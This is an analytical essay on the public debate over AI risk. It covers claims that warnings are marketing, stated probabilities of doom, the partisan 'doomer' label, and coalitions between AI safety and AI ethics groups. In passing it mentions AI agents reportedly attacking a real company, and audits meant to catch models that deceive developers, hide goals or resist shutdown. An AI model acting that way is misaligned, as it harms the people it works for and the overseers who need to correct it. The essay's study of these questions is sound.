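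A GZERO Media column made a milder case in September 2026. It said Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that excitement about powerful models would help them do so. It added that they were spending huge sums, much of it borrowed, on data centres but struggling to finance and build them fast enough, so an agreed slowdown would give them time. But the column called the underlying risks real and credited executives with "some legitimate concern". It judged their rhetoric exaggerated, though not always deliberately.

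In October, Alexander replied to the suspicion on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, calling all the conspiracy stories "clearly false". He began with people who have nothing to sell. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

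Alexander's second argument is that Amodei, Musk and Altman can't have invented the fear of AI to promote their companies, because they voiced it before they had those companies. Amodei didn't work in technology in 2013, when he was debating the danger with Yudkowsky, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Alexander's remaining argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

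The argument about timing is convincing against the claim that the executives made up the danger. Alexander's comparison between insiders and outsiders is less complete, because he cites a survey showing that many outsiders are worried but gives no matching figure for company staff. Field's small survey supports him, though, since its industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated.

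But an executive can believe in a danger and also choose when to mention it, how forcefully, and which remedy to propose. GZERO Media's mixed account allows for that, and early sincerity doesn't rule it out. Altman's 2015 post, which Alexander quotes as evidence of sincerity, also says that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Altman believed in the danger and also wanted rules that favoured some developers over others. Anyone who starts a company because they think others would build AI recklessly will probably count themselves among the good guys.

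Rules can also protect large companies even if nobody intends them to. In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation to prevent extinction hadn't thought much about how regulatory capture might make extinction more likely. Answering him would require working out who could afford to comply with the proposed rules, whether or not the executives are sincere.

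Alexander's reply also does not address the objection in Prospect, which is that the industry sets the terms of the debate. The magazine accepts that technology executives "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Bender told the magazine that journalists treat insiders as experts and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". If she is right, proof that the insiders are sincere would make journalists defer to them even more.

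### Stated probabilities of doom

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger supported him with an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade. GZERO Media reported the estimate as "somewhere around" 10%, and Prospect as more than 10%. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about it, he called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect objected that almost nobody asked where the number came from.

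When someone states the risk of an AI catastrophe as a percentage, listeners may mistake a personal judgment for a measurement, because percentages usually come from counting something, such as patients who recovered. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of disaster, make this objection to "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They want people to examine each step on the way to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics, which they think would usually reveal a more familiar risk with a more ordinary remedy.

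The figures also sound more comparable than they are.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI wiping out humanity within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–50% | AI destroying humanity |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI killing everyone |
| Over half of the surveyed researchers | At least 10% | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power |
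| Harvard audience, after the event | 70% (median) | Existential risk if nobody restrains AI |

Only some of these estimates have a deadline. Christiano's is conditional on AI reaching human level, and the Harvard audience's is conditional on nobody holding AI back. As a result, two people could give very different numbers without disagreeing about anything, or mean different things by the same number.

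Vague words have the same fault, but worse. If Hubinger had written "a serious risk", one reader might have understood 1% and another 60%, and neither would have known that they disagreed. Because Hubinger gave a number, Hinton could say whether he found it reasonable, and a critic can ask Hubinger what would move him to 5%. The objection is therefore strongest against a bare percentage. A speaker can answer most of it by naming the event, the deadline and the conditions, giving a range, and admitting that the estimate is a judgment. Few of those details will fit in a headline, and a speaker who wants to be trusted has to take that into account.

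### "Doomer" as a political label

"Doomer" usually means someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. In autumn 2026, opponents of regulation used the word for people they said wanted to control AI. The Dossier, an American newsletter, accused "AI doomers" of seeking a cartel, "a U.N. for AI" and "a Paris Climate Deal 2.0 with China". By its account, Vice President JD Vance said AI companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "made up".

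A later issue of The Dossier divides doomers into two camps. One consists of effective altruists around San Francisco who want to halt AI. The other is corporate, and its main example is Amodei, whose company builds some of the most powerful models in the world. Both are doomers, according to the newsletter, because both want "the right people" in charge. The issue describes most doomers as "genuinely sincere" but also calls them cult members. It claims that plenty of them have advocated "terrorist-like behavior" but doesn't name any who have.

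The newsletter adds partisanship to the suspicion that AI warnings are marketing. It ties the warnings to Democratic donors, the pandemic, climate treaties and the United Nations, all of which many of its readers presumably dislike already. Those readers can dismiss a warning about AI without considering the technology itself.

Like Gebru, The Dossier puts "safety" in scare quotes, blames effective altruism, and objects to a few companies gathering power. But Gebru and her co-authors wanted the law to make companies disclose how they build their models, while The Dossier warns about what regulators would do. A safety researcher who hears the same accusations from left and right may wrongly conclude that the accusers want the same thing.

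The Dossier says the doomers' campaign has "backfired". Its evidence is statements by politicians and executives, many of whom had their own reasons to oppose a slowdown. These statements don't show what the public thinks. The label also can't explain why conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei, since the first round took place before the autumn campaign.

Partisan labels could still do lasting damage, because AI has so far divided Americans much less than other sciences have. In 2025 Walter and colleagues found a gap of 0.28 points between liberals' and conservatives' overall ratings of AI science, compared with 0.85 for science in general and, in 2023, 1.32 for climate science. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United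 States, "at least not yet". In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) still described AI as an issue that hadn't strongly polarised advanced democracies. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a Future of Life Institute official who was delighted to have both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on his side. If people come to associate warnings about AI with one party, a speaker's tone may stop mattering to half the audience.

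### What would a change in the polls mean?

Surveys from before September 2026 provide a baseline. Walter and colleagues found no significant change in overall opinion of AI science between February 2024 and February 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI, and that this share had held steady. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, more people doubted that AI developers had good intentions than believed they did.

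If a pollster repeated these questions after September 2026 and found more concern about AI and less trust in the companies, the averages wouldn't show whether tone caused the change. The warnings had become more dramatic by then, but so had the news. People had learned that OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. In little more than a week that September, Coxon resigned, Hubinger published his estimate, Amodei called for a slower pace and President Trump rejected the idea. A reader might trust AI companies less because Coxon sounded desperate, because he accused them of gambling with people's lives, because of the attack, or because the president was talking about a "SICK conspiracy". If liberals came to trust the people who warn about AI and conservatives stopped trusting them, the average might not change at all.

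The survey questions also cover different groups, which makes the results harder to interpret. "AI scientists", "AI developers" and "people who warn about AI" overlap, and someone could lose trust in AI developers because they believe the people who warn about AI.

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people calm, alarmed and contemptuous versions of the same warning, in the same week and attributed to the same speaker. They would then have to ask separately whether the speaker seemed competent, honest and well-meaning, whether the warning was true, and what governments should do. Hou and colleagues came close with paired articles, but the articles in each pair differed in how humanlike they made the software sound, and all were neutral in mood.

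## What has helped the two communities work together?

In the summer of 2025, AI safety and AI ethics groups successfully opposed the same clause in a federal budget bill. The clause, which the House of Representatives had passed in May, would have stopped American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified to Congress against it. The Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that supports safety laws, campaigned against it. Forty state attorneys general and Steve Bannon also objected. Several large technology companies supported the clause because it would spare them from following different rules in every state. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

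Opponents of the ban on state AI laws had different views about AI. People who work on discrimination wanted to keep state laws on automated hiring and lending. Safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate the most powerful models while Congress did nothing. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had nearly accepted a weaker version of the ban, worried about children and Tennessee's musicians. They could all oppose the ban without agreeing on which state laws were good.

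A common opponent and a narrow demand probably helped the most, though that is an inference from who joined and what they asked for. Shared wording can't have mattered much, since many of the groups made their own case in their own words. The victory was incomplete, because in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Agreement without shared reasons

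The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this sort of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical outcome without agreeing on why it is right. Suppose two judges rule for an injured worker. One thinks the employer was careless, and the other thinks employers can insure against accidents more cheaply than workers can. They can sign the same order without deciding whose theory of law is better.

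In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended this approach for AI policy. They wanted people in the two communities to cooperate on policies that would serve both sets of concerns, while keeping their own reasons. The main attraction is speed, since a legislature may vote long before philosophers agree on how much future people matter, if they ever do.

But such an agreement covers only the decision people made. When a new case comes up, they have to go back to their reasons, which differ. The opponents of the ban on state laws would probably have split at once if asked to write a federal law instead.

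### A bill that divided people

Agreeing on a whole law had already proved hard in California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over "critical harms" such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

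People who cared mainly about present harms were divided over the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women asked the governor to sign it. Mozilla, which campaigns for an open internet, joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in raising concerns about how it would affect open-source developers. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that spring that safety isn't a property of a model, because the harm depends on how and where people use the model.

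Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. AI ethics researchers had been making a similar argument for years. Their support might not have saved the bill, since Newsom was also under heavy pressure from the industry. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits. The smaller demands may have helped persuade him, as may an expert report he had commissioned in the meantime.

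### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a very short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (AI vastly more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

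The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reads as if FLI had learned something since its pause letter. The condition about public buy-in partly meets the complaint Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023 that a privileged few were deciding everyone's future. FLI also blames technology companies for pursuing a dangerous technology without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent", and it lists extinction last among the dangers.

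However, a coalition that includes Bannon and Prince Harry is broad in a different way from one that includes safety and ethics researchers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to demand a ban on it, and might worry that signing would make the idea look respectable. Rewording the demand can't remove these objections, because it assumes that somebody might build superintelligence. The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign either, and their companies kept building more powerful models.

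The statement probably attracted so many people because it was short, had an unpopular opponent, and didn't ask anyone to say why superintelligence would be bad. The signatories didn't say how to measure consensus or buy-in, so it is unclear what would satisfy them, and a bishop and a computer scientist could easily disagree about when to lift the ban.

### "Pacing", not "pause"

The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case the world wanted to use them later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. They said they worried that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

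The first version had 1,171 signatories, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several vice-presidents. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. Support seems to have varied by company, as about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. But people who didn't sign hadn't necessarily refused, and some may not have heard of the letter.

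Those figures come from a count quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about extinction, thinks the wording helped a lot in attracting signatures. The signatories asked for preparation instead of action, chose "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out how bad things could get. He would have liked them to be more explicit about existential risk, but thinks fewer people would then have signed.

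The signatories' own comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google, who has studied the present harms of language models, objected instead to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, because he would rather have a plan than panic. The signatories give different reasons for supporting the same request, which makes the letter a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement.

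The letter from AI company employees is a poor example of cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics. Only those employees could sign it, which excluded most of the people who had objected to the pause letter. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. It criticizes the letter for leaving out issues such as who should own AI and whether the public has a right to refuse it. Adding a sentence on ownership would have answered this criticism, but many of the signatories would presumably not have signed.

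### Five authors and a go-between

A smaller group reached a more detailed agreement. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The same month Kapoor and Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In their newsletter of the same name, they explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

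That November the five of them published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing 11 points on which they agreed. They reached agreement by defining their terms and restricting most of the predictions to the next few years, and they still disagree "wildly" about the long run. By "strong AGI" they meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would no longer be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

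The policy points are more surprising, given that Kapoor and Narayanan had written of "fever dreams about AGI" in 2023. All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They wanted independent auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that understand the technology. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it will happen.

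The disagreements stayed in the text. Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls will help manage AI even if alignment is imperfect. The other three agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

According to the participants, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, talked to the others at several meetings, brought them together and wrote the first draft. Some of them had also attended a two-day workshop that July at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were "quite surprised" to fail. It is reasonable to infer that these meetings built trust. Keeping to the near future clearly also helped.

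Part of the agreement may no longer hold. All five wrote that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", and Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030. By autumn 2026 he expected runaway progress in 2027, so he may no longer accept that point. He has no reason to withdraw his support for auditors, however. People can still agree on a policy when they no longer share the forecasts behind it, as long as they had separate reasons for the policy.

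The joint text also doesn't settle the quarrel between the two communities. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical about superintelligence, but they don't speak for AI ethics as a whole, and the text doesn't mention discrimination or surveillance.

### Meeting without signing anything

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both communities in its name. Stuart Russell leads it, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Researchers can attend without endorsing any claim about extinction or any particular law. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as an attempt to build "hybrid communities" and suggest other approaches, such as joint doctoral programmes and shared peer-review standards.

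An association's success is harder to judge because no vote decides it. One test would be whether people who meet at its conferences later write papers together, which co-authorship records could show in a few years. Its leadership could put some people off. Russell advised on the pause letter, so a suspicious ethics researcher might see the association as a safety project with a broader name.

Organisations can also discuss their disagreements in public. In November 2025 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center invited Kak, an accelerationist and a policy lead from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to discuss where they "most productively disagree", according to the center's *AI Triad*. The event lasted an hour, which is long enough to correct misconceptions about each side's views but hardly enough time to draft a policy.

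The table compares how much each factor probably contributed to these attempts. SB 1047 is missing because it divided people.

| Attempt | Wording | Common opponent | Narrow demand | Personal trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the ban on state laws | Little | Much | Much | Little |
| Statement on superintelligence | Much | Some | Little | Unknown |
| Joint text by the five authors | Some | None | Much | Much |
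| IASEAI | Some | None | None | Probably much |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Much | None | Much | Unknown |

Most of these entries are inferences. The entries for the joint text and *Pacing the Frontier* are the best supported, because participants described how they worked or why they signed. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the factors, because the coalitions with narrow demands differed in many other ways.

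### Where an agreement on audits would break

Independent audits seem like the ideal policy for an incompletely theorised agreement. The Future of Life Institute wanted them in 2023, the five authors wanted them in 2025, and AI ethics has long studied auditing methods. A hypothetical agreement signed by everyone might read, "An independent auditor must examine every powerful AI model before its release."

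People can sign the same statement supporting AI audits for different reasons. A safety researcher may sign because an auditor might catch a model that deceives its developers, an ethics researcher because an auditor might catch one that discriminates, and a company executive because a good report will reassure customers. A legislator then has to turn the statement into law, even though its signers want different things from an audit.

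| Question | A safety researcher might answer | An ethics researcher might answer |
|---|---|---|
| What should auditors test? | Hacking, deception, resistance to shutdown | Discrimination, privacy, the use of people's work without permission |
| When? | During training, before anyone can use the model | After release as well, wherever the model affects people |
| Who should the auditors be? | Specialists with deep access to the model | A team that includes people whom the system affects |
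| Who may read the report? | Perhaps only officials, since details could help attackers | The public |
| What follows from a bad result? | The company stops training | The company withdraws the product and compensates people |

Some of these answers are compatible. Auditors can run both sets of tests and publish everything except the details that would help a hacker. But the agreement breaks down when one answer rules out another, because the sentence both researchers share doesn't help them choose. If auditors have time and money for only one more month of work, the safety researcher wants them to keep looking for hidden goals in the model, while the ethics researcher wants them to examine a bank that already uses an earlier version to reject loans.

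It could also split differently, with both researchers on one side and the executive on the other. In September 2026 Amodei compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators only have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

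Karpf's objection applies whichever danger is worse. A safety researcher who fears a hidden defect and an ethics researcher who fears bias both need the company to act on the auditor's report. If they wrote the penalty into the sentence before asking for signatures, the executive might not sign, but the two researchers would have a stronger agreement.

### Five proposed remedies

Bristow and colleagues recommend five ways to bring the two communities together. They give supporting examples but don't test whether the recommendations reduce hostility, so the record of actual coalitions is some of the best evidence available.

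The most ambitious approach is to build institutions with room for both sets of concerns, giving each to a different team. This can stop people from arguing about which concern is legitimate, but somebody must still divide the budget. The American government's AI Safety Institute shows how a shared institution can become another subject of dispute. In March 2024 a coalition of groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, AI Now and Mozilla wrote to the commerce secretary about the institute's work. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains that the coalition insisted that addressing theoretical risks begins with the ways AI is hurting people now. The signatories were asking safety researchers to accept an order of priorities, which is much harder than accepting a policy.

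They also recommend "broad church" collaborations. Their examples include open letters calling for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and for legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems. Each demand was fairly specific, as was the one in the successful campaign against the ban on state laws.

Another proposal is to test disputed claims, as the experiments on whether extinction headlines distract readers did. Those experiments should have made at least the claim about public concern less contentious. But evidence doesn't always bring people together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. The worried group ended with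 a median estimate of 20% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The researchers estimated that learning the answer to one of the best near-term questions would close only about a twentieth of the gap. The participants were patient and had agreed to cooperate, so rudeness can't explain why the gap remained.

Bristow and colleagues also want more people to act as surprising validators, who publicly agree with the side they are expected to oppose. Their examples include an AI ethics researcher who admits that not all recent AI hype is snake oil, and safety researchers who criticise colleagues for dismissing harms short of extinction or ask them to stop talking about "p(doom)". Such people can correct pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but keep quiet because each thinks nobody else shares it. This remedy needs few resources and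 no institution. But a validator who agrees with the other side too often may lose standing with her own, and then she no longer surprises or persuades anyone.

Their remaining proposal is democratic oversight, for example through assemblies of ordinary people. This answers a demand made in the reply to the pause letter, that the people AI affects should have a say. But two of their examples are a grant programme that OpenAI funded and a forum that Meta ran. A company that pays for an assembly can choose the question and ignore the answer. An assembly would be more convincing if a legislature had to respond to it.

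### Critical bridging, and the case against it

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, in which the two communities work together and state their disagreements openly. The communities would debate in a structured way (for example, in a workshop where each side attacks the other's methods), agree on the definition of a problem, and jointly produce things such as tests or standards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't ask the communities to merge or adopt one philosophy. They think this might even be harmful, because separate groups can explore different ideas.

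They choose practical problems. One is how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, researchers have proved that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Ethics researchers often care about privacy and safety researchers about robustness, so a team from one field could easily make the other's job harder without noticing. Another problem is who should control powerful models. Safety researchers worry about criminals misusing models that anyone can download, while ethics researchers worry about a few companies deciding who gets access.

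None of the 59 bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found deals with making models robust against attack, a subject that appears in a fifth of the papers that ignore the other field. Bridging papers mostly discuss values and governance, and even there they have gaps. Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety, but in only one of the 21 from AI ethics. It comes up in seven of the 26 ethics papers in the confrontational group. These numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but they fit a common fear about bridging, that people who want to get along stop asking awkward questions about power.

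That fear is part of the case against bridging the two communities. If a nonprofit with three employees and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars meet as equals, the meeting hides how unequal they are. The company can hire the nonprofit's staff, withhold its data, or leave and carry on as before. After the British summit of 2023, Kak complained of "a complete industry capture of this conversation". In the AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, she worried that even people who win regulation may get rules that entrench the industry.

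Joint texts also tend to leave out whatever either side finds hardest to accept. Mowshowitz wanted *Pacing the Frontier* to mention extinction explicitly, and Truthout wanted it to address ownership, but it does neither. Officials may then treat the watered-down text as all that its signatories want. A critic who shares a platform with a company also lends it credibility, whatever she says there.

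Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that bridging might dilute meaningful governance in some cases, and that people can borrow the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do. They also leave funding out of their study, although they think it may be a main cause of confrontation. Kasirzadeh has a post at Google DeepMind as well as at a university, so a critic could say that the paper illustrates the problem, though that wouldn't show that its recommendation is wrong.

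The case against bridging is strongest for partnerships with AI companies and much weaker for two academics who design a test together. Critics sometimes treat the two as the same because so many safety researchers work for companies. A group worried about dilution can also cooperate on one demand and keep campaigning for the rest, as the opponents of the ban on state laws did. Kak herself joined the discussion at Harvard two years after her complaint about the summit, and there is little reason to think this made her less critical.

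### Do harsh critics help the moderates?

Some people think the harshest critics are useful even if nobody wants to cooperate with them, because they make everyone else look reasonable. Social scientists call such critics a radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, tested the idea in two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement.

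In experiments, people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. This seems to be because a group that organises marches looks less extreme next to people who destroy property, and people identify with it more. The effect came from radical tactics, not radical aims. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in earlier experiments that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out, so radicals may lose support themselves while helping moderates.

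If the result carries over to AI, Yudkowsky's wish to halt AI research indefinitely wouldn't by itself make milder safety groups more popular, because it is a radical aim, not a radical tactic. Angry tweets are closer to a tactic, but insulting a philosopher is much less extreme than damaging property. It is also unclear who would count as the radical flank of which group. Gebru's attacks might make other AI ethics researchers look moderate, but she and the Future of Life Institute don't consider themselves part of one movement.

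Moderates also benefit from contrast with radicals only if the audience can tell the two groups apart. Mowshowitz complains that many opponents of *Pacing the Frontier* ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down now. When The Dossier calls both Amodei and the people who want to halt AI "doomers", its readers see one group, and the moderates may be judged by the radicals' reputation.

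Simpson and his colleagues measured support among bystanders, but people who hope to cooperate need the goodwill of the people harsh critics attack. A contemptuous thread about AI safety might increase public sympathy for moderate ethics groups but also convince a safety researcher not to answer their emails.
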